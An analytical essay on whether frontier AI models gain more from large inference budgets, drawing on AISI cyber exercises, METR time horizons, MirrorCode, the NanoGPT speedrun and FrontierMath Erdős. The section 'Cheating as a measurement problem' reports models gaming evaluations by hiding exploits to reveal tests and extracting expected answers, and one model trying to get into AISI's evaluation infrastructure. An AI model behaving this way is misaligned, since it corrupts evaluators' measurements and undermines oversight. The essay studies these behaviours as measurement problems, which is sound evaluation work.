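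Some of the gain in reach is really a gain in reliability, because the study counts a task as within reach only if a model solves it at least twice in five attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has an 8% chance of meeting that threshold, so the task will usually count as out of reach. If its successor has a 40% chance per attempt, its chance of meeting the threshold is 66%, and the study will probably record a newly unlocked task. Yet the older model could already solve it for anyone prepared to try often enough.

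The efficiency figures have a different weakness. They cover only tasks that a model can solve, and newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis on tasks that every model had unlocked. The savings survived on the four benchmarks that had shown them, but on the cyber exercises the newest model now needed 40% of the oldest model's tokens instead of 25%. All 27 exercises left in that comparison were easy ones, which suggests that newer models save most on hard tasks. The paper's appendix reads the relevant coefficient the other way, as larger savings on easier tasks, but by its own equation a positive value means that the savings shrink as tasks get easier. (The researchers put little weight on these difficulty effects, which were unstable on other benchmarks.)

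### GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4

Brown's example looks like a gain in efficiency. GPT-5.5 is well ahead of GPT-5.4 when both use the same number of tokens, but barely ahead when both use as much compute as they can. This is what we would see if GPT-5.5 only needed fewer tokens to reach the same performance. Its curve of performance against tokens would be GPT-5.4's shifted to the left, and the gap would close where both curves flatten out.

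But Brown's two plots use different tests, which may explain why one gap is small and the other is large. If both models nearly complete a test at maximum compute, the gap there will be small however much better the newer model is. To check whether the tests explain the difference, someone would have to plot both models' curves on one test that is too hard for either to nearly complete.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both performed well above the earlier trend on cyber tasks in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). However, the test capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, and a low cap favors efficient models. If a new model needs a quarter as many tokens as its predecessor, it can do as much with 2.5 million tokens as its predecessor could with 10 million, so this result doesn't show a higher ceiling.

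### What a steeper curve can show

Reach and reliability describe what a model achieves by the end of a long run, while Brown's premise concerns how much of that achievement came from the run's length. The closest measure in McFadyen and colleagues is the slope of each capability curve, which is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. The slope is measured from the budget where a model first passes 5% to the budget where its curve flattens or the test ends.

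Kendall's τ measures how well the order of the slopes matches the order of release. It is +1 if the two orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Newer models had steeper curves on the cyber exercises (τ = 0.94), and to some extent on FrontierMath and TerminalBench (0.60 each). Release order had little or no relation to slope on SWE-Bench Pro (0.20), Humanity's Last Exam (0.07) and HealthBench (−0.07). With only six models, a τ of 0.60 means that 12 of the 15 possible pairs are in the expected order, and a random order would match at least that well about 7% of the time. A random order would be much less likely to produce the cyber result, which covers ten models.

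The slope also depends on the final score, because it equals the final score minus 5 points, divided by the width of the rising part of the curve. A model that ends higher therefore tends to have a steeper slope, even if its scores are higher by the same proportion at every budget. If an older model goes from 20% to 30% and a newer one from 40% to 60%, both improve by half, but the newer one gains twice as many points.

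A simple model makes the difficulty clearer. Let p be the chance of solving a task that takes a skilled person time t, when the budget is B tokens:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·log B − c·log t)))

Here a is the model's general ability, b is how much it benefits from each tenfold increase in budget, and c is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The slope of its capability curve on that task is b·p·(1 − p). This is largest when p is 50% and less than a fifth as large when p is 5% or 95%. So even if every model has the same b, a stronger model has a steeper curve on tasks that are hard for both and a flatter one on tasks that are easy for both.

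In a simulated corporate break-in called The Last Ones, the oldest of the five models tested (Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5) and the newest (Mythos Preview) levelled off before the cap of 100 million tokens, while the three in between were still improving. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving because the task was too hard for it, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. A plateau can therefore mean that a model is too weak to use the extra compute or that it has little left to gain on the test.

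Brown's premise depends on whether b has grown from one generation to the next. Raw scores can't show whether it has, because they depend on other factors as well as b.

### Time horizons at different budgets

Time horizons are better suited to the question. Setting p to the chosen success rate q and solving the equation above for t gives the horizon:

log t = (a + b·log B − ln(q / (1 − q))) / c

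If b and c are the same for all models, raising the budget B twentyfold multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, 20^(b/c). This factor doesn't depend on a model's general ability or its token efficiency, since a model that needs a quarter of the tokens behaves as if B were four times larger at every budget. The horizon would then double equally fast whether testers allowed 2.5 million tokens or 50 million.

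AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did on its cyber exercises. It estimated the 80% horizon of frontier models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. According to The Decoder, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at that budget, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

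These figures imply that the benefit of a large budget is quite new. Extended backwards from 2 and 14 hours, the two trends meet ten to twelve months earlier, when twenty times the budget would have made no difference for the best models. This overstates the change, since even o3 from April 2025, the oldest of the ten models on these exercises, was still improving at 50 million tokens. But the direction matches reports from AISI and Irregular that earlier agents mostly kept failing when given more tokens. If the horizons are sound, this change is the best evidence for Brown's premise, because neither higher ability nor better efficiency alone would produce it.

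(The larger budget doesn't account for the whole of the apparent acceleration. In February, AISI had put the doubling time at 4.7 months, or about 143 days. Roughly half of the drop from there to 40–50 days comes from looking at a more recent period that includes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.)

Differences between individual models are less striking. AISI mentions one recent model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range of budgets, a sixfold gain compared with sevenfold at the frontier. The proportional gains are nearly the same, although the gap between this model and the frontier widens from about 1.3 hours to 10 hours, which looks large on a chart with a linear axis.

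### Test suites that run out of hard tasks

The 14-hour horizon at the larger budget is an extrapolation beyond any task the models attempted, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them.

In May, AISI explained why it kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens despite knowing that this understated what models could do. Without the cap, success rates were so high that horizons became impossible to calculate. If a model succeeds about as often on long tasks as on short ones, the curve's slope, c, is close to zero, and because the formula divides by c, it can give almost any horizon. The cap makes models fail some tasks, which gives the curve a slope to fit and keeps results comparable from year to year.

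Even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens, the suite was nearly too easy for the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the cap. These results seem inconsistent with a frontier time horizon of only 2 hours at that budget. AISI doesn't say which models set the frontier figure, but if Mythos Preview is among them, it must have failed on shorter tasks, and human working time is then a poor guide to how hard a task is for such a model.

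For its later estimate at 50 million tokens, AISI used a penalised fit, which favours moderate coefficients and so gives a finite estimate where an ordinary fit might not. The estimate therefore depends partly on the penalty. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in the penalty it used for its own software tasks had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. AISI's steeper trend depends heavily on its newest models at its largest budget, where the data constrain the fit least.

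At about the same time, METR's suite ran short of tasks hard enough to distinguish strong models. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Budget was probably not the main obstacle, because METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. A bigger budget can't reveal more capability on a test that the model already passes, so the model's ceiling can remain unmeasured at any budget.

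Writing longer tasks helps, but it weakens comparisons with older models. After METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. Evaluators can test how an old model performs with 50 million tokens only until its developer withdraws it.

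Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for cyber tasks, multiples of the horizon overstate the gains of older models, which fell in the easier range, and understate a rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours. This would strengthen Brown's premise, but Fithian used METR's data, not AISI's.

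In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a further update METR published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Models were weaker on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. So a suite can run out of hard software tasks while other kinds of work remain well beyond the models, and a single time horizon doesn't describe both kinds of work.

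### Cheating as a measurement problem

Cheating also distorts the estimate most on long tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

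The 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

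Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that an honest attempt would have failed, which nobody observed. Like a run that hit its token cap, a run with a cheat ended without showing whether the model could do the work, so 11.3 hours is best read as a lower bound. The 270-hour figure assumes that the model could have done every task it cheated on without cheating, which is also hard to believe.

(METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. It relied for this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions.)

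Cheating doesn't seem to increase steadily with capability. All five models tested in AISI's cyber evaluations tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. These are lower bounds, since the automated monitor may have missed cases. GPT-5.6 Sol set a record for cheating in METR's tests but came second in AISI's, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model.

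A longer run gives a model more time to find the honest solution, but also more time to find a fault in the test. One model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure during a task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. Neither METR nor The Decoder's account of AISI's work reports cheating rates by token budget, so it isn't known how many late successes in very long runs come from shortcuts.

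### Where newer models gain less

Several findings seem to directly contradict Brown's premise. For example, fresh starts help newer models less. This correlation is strongest on TerminalBench (τ = −0.73) and weakest on SWE-Bench Pro (−0.33). On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though the test has so few problems that this may be noise.

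However, McFadyen and colleagues hold the total budget fixed, so a smaller advantage for ten short runs also means a better return from one long run. This fits the view that newer models are better at sustained work, but it limits Brown's premise to compute spent in series. Someone who can only run many short attempts, perhaps because time is short, may find that a newer model gains less from the extra attempts.

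Repeated submissions within a run show a similar pattern, though the data are weaker. On Humanity's Last Exam, newer models gained less from trying again without feedback on whether they were right (τ = −0.47). With feedback, the relation almost disappeared (τ = −0.07). On HealthBench, newer models gained slightly more. The decline could occur because newer models get more answers right the first time and have fewer left to correct, even if they are just as good at revising.

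AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. It has not yet published the analysis. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task and each makes five attempts, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time by chance. Chance has no effect on tasks that both models always solve or always fail. Some of these reversals are therefore probably noise, but the rest would mean that a safe result for the latest model on a given task does not show that the previous model is safe on it.

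On open-ended problems, *When Agents Slow Down* found that curves of Elo rating against compute had the same general shape for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model. Elo ratings have no maximum, so a strong model's curve can't flatten just because it has reached the top of the scale, as it can on most benchmarks. The similar shapes are evidence against the idea that greater ability changes how a model responds to compute. But the curves could still differ in steepness, and the paper compared sizes of one model rather than successive generations.

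The broadest contrary evidence comes from an analysis by Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote it as a fellow at MIRI and doesn't speak for the institute. He grouped published results by half-year of release and fitted a line for each period, up to the budget with the highest score. Over successive periods, the gain per token fell steadily on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and went up and down on other benchmarks. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew.

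The disagreement could come from a difference in how he and McFadyen and colleagues measure slopes. He describes his as points per additional token, while theirs are points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose an older model rises from 40% to 60% between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and a newer one rises from 40% to 80% between 1,000 and 100,000. Both gain 20 points per tenfold increase, but the newer model gains less than a fifth as much per token because its improvement continues over a much wider range. His lines also combine results from many different models, with no common scaffold, so they can't show how any one model responds to a larger budget. His benchmarks are mostly question-and-answer tests. The two analyses share one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, and they agree that newer models do not have steeper curves on it.

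Ruiloba Portilla's cleanest comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every budget. It gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks. This pattern would also appear if both models responded to compute in the same way and differed only in how much of each test they still couldn't solve, so it doesn't by itself show that larger models use compute better.

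He also estimated how far extra inference can replace training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders. On these figures, tokens are a somewhat better substitute for training than he reports, and better still if the less heavily trained models are also smaller, since each of their tokens then takes less computation. Extra tokens only help up to a point, because scores at each level of training level off, and beyond that no number of tokens in his data lets the less heavily trained models catch up.

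## Single hard tasks run at very high budgets

A benchmark with a hundred tasks becomes expensive when each attempt costs hundreds of dollars, so some evaluators have spent heavily on a few very hard tasks instead. One success shows that the model can do the task at that price, but measuring how often it succeeds takes many more runs.

### A simulated attack that takes 30 million tokens

The Last Ones is AISI's simulated break-in to a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, and gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

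No model that AISI tested could complete the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first to complete it, in April, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, according to The Decoder, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

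Only three of the first Mythos Preview's ten runs completed the task, so a tester who could pay for only one run would probably have recorded a failure, even with 100 million tokens. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed across all ten. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, which is little better than Opus 4.6.

The price of a success also depends on how one counts. A single completion may need only 30 million tokens, but an attacker pays for the failed runs too. If those ran to their cap, three completions took between 790 million and a billion tokens, or roughly 300 million each. (A larger cap doesn't always bring this down. AISI expects the cost per success to fall at first as budgets grow and then to rise, because the extra tokens prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.)

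Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The improvement from 3 to 6 may therefore be partly luck.

The Decoder reports that performance rose up to the 100-million-token limit, but McFadyen and colleagues found that Mythos Preview's had levelled off by then.

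The simulated network has no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent can keep trying for as long as its tokens last. In a defended network, each further attempt would risk detection. The figure of 30 million tokens therefore applies to this exercise, and a real target could require far more.

### Nineteen days on one program

Some software projects need even longer runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR. In each task, the model has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. It can run the original program, read the documentation and test its own version as it goes. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program gives exactly the right output on every test, including the roughly one third that the model never sees.

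The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure command for editing dates. The task therefore doesn't count as solved under the benchmark's rule, although Clark (2026) calls it solved in his newsletter. Epoch AI reasonably describes the result as near-perfect, but a table of strict pass rates would show only a failure.

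The most expensive run that Epoch AI mentions was on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI doesn't report its result. The Decoder reports that every model failed the most complex tasks, so this run may well have failed too.

In the original experiments, each attempt had no time limit and a budget of a billion tokens, or more for the largest programs. The current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens but stops each attempt after seven days. A 19-day run would end less than halfway through, regardless of how many tokens it had left.

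AISI found that the fewest tokens an agent needs grows with human working time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. This allows a rough check on whether a billion tokens is enough. Seventeen weeks of work is about 34 times the 20 hours for The Last Ones, so scaling up from 30 million tokens gives between 350 million and a billion. The original budget was therefore about the minimum for the hardest programs of that size. However, individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and the starting point comes from a different field.

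(AISI also puts the rule in words: a minute of human work costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour costs millions and a week costs billions. That is much steeper than its own formula. An hour is 60 minutes, so with a power of at most 1 the tokens should grow no more than 60-fold, where the verbal version suggests about a thousandfold.)

Opus 4.7 leads the published results with 56%, and Clark quotes Epoch AI and METR as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The comparison is between models at large budgets, so it doesn't show how much of either score came from the budget. The models may also have seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI argues that memory can't explain most of the results, because models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to remember. Cheating is a smaller worry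 here than in METR's time-horizon tests, because no agent managed to cheat with the current scaffold when the researchers told it to.

### The spend at which people overtake agents

A pass-or-fail task gives little evidence of whether an agent's returns are flattening during a run. Optimisation tasks are more informative because the score can keep improving. METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

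METR started six models from the record of March 2026, 85.56 seconds, and gave each one run of up to $10,000 over five days. It then compared them with people at the same spend. If s_A(x) is the agent's improvement after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the human improvement, a later METR note defines the expenditure horizon as

x* = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

that is, the largest sum at which the agent still does at least as well as people would. The human figure comes from interviews with two leading contestants and from a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. METR settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, and calls this highly uncertain.

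GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Their apparent progress disappeared when METR measured their solutions again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting record, and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. METR estimates that people with $10,000 would have gained 4%.

METR describes the newer models' progress as roughly log-linear into the thousands of dollars. Progress beyond that range can be estimated from its robustness check, which recalculated the horizons of the two best models under three assumptions about the cost of human progress. The agent and the human have made the same improvement where their curves cross, so dividing each horizon by the assumed cost of a 1% improvement gives a point on the agent's curve.

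| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: improvement by then | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 gained about three quarters of a percentage point between $160 and $2,300, and then almost nothing as spending quadrupled to $9,400. Its curve therefore plateaus even on a logarithmic axis. Opus 4.8's gains also slowed, though its last figure is less reliable because it lies beyond METR's stated maximum of $10,000. The flattening doesn't depend on the shaky estimate of human costs, which is used here only to locate points on the agents' curves.

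So on this task, with this scaffold, Brown's second premise fails at a price almost any evaluator could afford. But METR ran each model only once. It gave the agents continuous access to 32 graphics processors, and experiments, rather than inference, made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5.5 may have spent as little as a few hundred dollars on inference by the time it levelled off. METR thinks a more economical scaffold would reach about the same level sooner, which would leave the horizon nearly unchanged.

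The agents' choice of ideas probably explains the plateau better than their low spending does. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly combinations of a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up, and 60% of Opus 4.8's, would be worth keeping. METR suggests that if agents can find only the easier improvements, they will beat people at first and then run out, and a second run will mostly find the same improvements. Earlier agents had already contributed to the starting record, so some of the easier improvements were gone before these runs began. Human contestants also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but they kept finding new kinds of improvement.

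If agents' returns no longer diminished faster than people's, agents might never fall behind at high budgets. The curves would then not cross, and the horizon would have no finite value. METR notes that if this held across frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions, including those in many developers' safety policies.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

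Some hard tasks in mathematics have answers that a computer can check with near certainty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 unsolved conjectures from the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. It had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

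A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different scaffolds, bringing its total to five.

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
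| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first problem is historically the most important. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, and how small the largest number can be in such a set of a given size. Erdős worked on it in 1931, aged 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

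OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software applied the $300 budget using the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. The failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that had cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a disproof of conjecture 1 at $405. The run therefore happened to measure two points on a capability curve, with two conjectures solved at $300 and three at about $550.

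The lower point is less certain because Astra was shown its remaining budget. When it had spent $300, the display showed about $160, and the model paced its work by that figure. If Astra had been told its budget was $300, it might have worked faster and solved more, as Jurkovic suspected of his agents, or worked less carefully and solved fewer.

The correction also raises the estimated cost of the benchmark run, which Adamczewski and Bloom put at roughly $20,000 (68 times $300). At the true prices, the run must have cost about $37,000, or $12,000 for each of its three solutions. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the additional ones cost at least $180,000. They produced only two new solutions, to conjectures 548 and 571.

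The one successful attempt at Conjecture 548 cost $363, less than the failed benchmark attempt had spent on it, so a new start or a change in the scaffold made the difference rather than a larger budget. Only the solution to 571, at $617, cost more than the benchmark run actually spent on an attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom rightly conclude that spending more leads to more discoveries, but the later discoveries cost about $90,000 each, and only one of them is evidence that longer runs help.

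### What the failed attempts leave open

Of the 63 conjectures that Astra didn't solve, Adamczewski and Bloom ran it on 56 between two and five times each, for a total of 172 failures. For any single conjecture, this is only weak evidence that Astra can't solve it. If Astra solves a problem in one attempt out of three, as it did with problems 548 and 571, three attempts will all fail 30% of the time.

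Together, the failures are more informative. If Astra's average chance of success had been 1.7% per attempt, 172 failures in a row would have happened only about 5% of the time. Its typical chance on these conjectures, at these budgets, was therefore probably below 2%. (This is a little harsh, since a conjecture belongs to the group only because every attempt at it failed.)

A model may also fail here because it found a correct argument but couldn't write it in Lean within the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the extreme example of an 18-page proof whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A model that found this proof would almost certainly have failed a test with a $300 budget.

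According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. That is 12 more than Astra had solved in Epoch AI's attempts, so about a fifth of the conjectures left unsolved by those attempts were solved within two months. Epoch AI lists the model and date only for solutions from its own attempts, so its list doesn't show whether the others needed a better model, a much larger budget or both. Either way, the September failures did not mark the limit of what AI could do by the end of October.

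### Successes without a denominator

The proof that needed 1.2 million lines of Lean was OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

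The model is a general-purpose one, and OpenAI found the result while testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many problems were in the collection, how many the model failed to solve or what the attempts cost. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." One solution from ten problems would be a much higher success rate than one from a thousand.

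OpenAI did publish a curve for this one problem. After verifying the proof, it tested how often its models succeeded with different amounts of inference compute. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reads the chart as showing success in about half of attempts at the largest token budget. At that rate, the original discovery was not a fluke, and four independent attempts would succeed at least once about 94% of the time.

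But OpenAI drew the curve because the model had already solved the problem, so that problem isn't representative of the rest of the collection. Success rates vary enormously across open problems. In Epoch AI's attempts, Astra solved conjecture 74 every time and never solved most of the others. A chart for conjecture 74 alone would suggest that a few hundred dollars is enough to solve open problems in general.

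The successful run may not have used an especially large amount of compute. In a blog post, Rybin estimates that it took no more than one or two million tokens, assuming that the full reasoning was 20 times as long as the 120-page summary OpenAI published. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate leaves out every failed attempt. If it is even roughly right, the winning run used far fewer tokens than a completed run of The Last Ones, and most of the compute behind the discovery may have gone into attempts that OpenAI hasn't described.

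Part of the model's contribution was persistence. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because such techniques take a long time and often fail. Most mathematicians also believed the conjecture, so few were looking for a counterexample. Someone with a large inference budget can pay for a model to follow many unpromising lines.

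People's choices matter as well as compute. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, already on general release, could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. Quanta Magazine reports that in August OpenAI announced ten further results from Astra, three of them solutions to Erdős problems. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable then proved one of the ten in their ordinary chat interfaces once people had pointed them at it.

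Those later solvers had an advantage even without an explicit hint, because they knew that a model could solve the problem. Someone who knows that a conjecture is false can also spend the whole budget looking for a counterexample. The budget needed to repeat a result therefore understates the budget needed to find it. However, some of what looked like a new capability that required a high budget was already available in released models at a low budget, but no one had asked them the right question.

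Selected successes are a poor guide to how a model will perform on the next problem. They are more relevant to misuse, because an attacker also selects targets. Someone who wants to break into any one of a thousand companies only needs a model that succeeds against the weakest of them. The price of a single successful run understates that attacker's cost, because it excludes finding the weak target.

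## What it would cost to measure a ceiling

Brown argues that nobody can measure the ceiling because it would cost too much. The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes him as saying that accurate results can take "dozens of queries on hundreds of problems", so measuring what a model can do with $1 million of inference might cost billions of dollars per release. His arithmetic is right. At $1 million per attempt, 24 attempts at each of 200 problems would cost $4.8 billion. But current tests spend so little per attempt that evaluators could raise their budgets a hundredfold before the total became a serious obstacle.

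### From ten dollars to ten million

With its cap of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At that average, five runs on each of the 71 cyber exercises that McFadyen and colleagues used, or 355 runs, would cost about $3,550. If each run cost the $10 million that Brown thinks a state could easily spend, the same test would cost $3.55 billion.

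| Spend per run | Cost of 355 runs | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3,550 | AISI's average run at 50 million tokens |
| $100 | $35,500 | Irregular's most expensive challenges |
| $1,000 | $355,000 | Epoch AI's costliest solution to an Erdős problem ($1,384) |
| $10,000 | $3.55 million | METR's cap for the NanoGPT speedrun |
| $10 million | $3.55 billion | Brown's state attacker |

Other recent evaluations belong in the top two rows. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a test of long AI research tasks, the average cost per task ranged from $3.90 for the cheapest model to $89.90 for Opus 4.7. *AgentTime* (2026), which tested whether agents can work for as long as they are asked to, put the cost of 666 runs at about $3,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $12,000 for GPT-6 Astra, or $4.50 and $18 per run. The whole study cost about $93,000, and it covered only three agents from two companies because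 of cost. Cost therefore already limits what a small research group can test. A developer deciding on a release can probably afford $355,000, and perhaps $3.55 million.

Evaluators wouldn't need all 355 runs at the top budget, since they could drop every task the model had already solved at a lower budget. If that removed 80% of the tasks, about 70 runs would remain, at a total cost of $700 million. AISI's early-stopping tool saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs in trials on public benchmarks, but it would save less here. Five runs per task is already few, and the tool requires extra data when successes are very rare, because a single success may be exactly what a safety test is meant to find.

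Negative results cost the most. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate on a task is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 runs that all fail, which would cost $590 million at $10 million a run.

A ceiling is too expensive to measure at budgets that only a state would spend. Below that, an evaluator can raise the budget tenfold at a time and stop when performance levels off, as GPT-5.5's did on the NanoGPT speedrun before spending reached $10,000. But performance may not level off. On the open-ended problems in *When Agents Slow Down*, solutions kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although each tenfold increase eventually helped no more than the one before.

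### How many tokens a long task needs

Whether anyone needs to test at $10 million depends partly on how much compute the hardest tasks take. AISI's power law linking tokens to human working time has an exponent of 0.7 to 1 and is based on 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. AISI also describes a much steeper relationship in words, in which a week's work takes billions of tokens. That implies an exponent of about 1.8 if a week is 40 hours.

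Swapped axes would explain only part of the mismatch. If human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 to 1, then tokens grow as human time to the power 1 to 1.43, which is still well short of 1.8. *Think Fast* (2026) states a similar relation in the first form, with human time growing as reasoning tokens to the power 0.85, so a task that takes a human ten times as long takes about 15 times as many tokens. This is only a loose check, because that study compares models on questions they answer without writing out their reasoning, while AISI's data come from agents at work.

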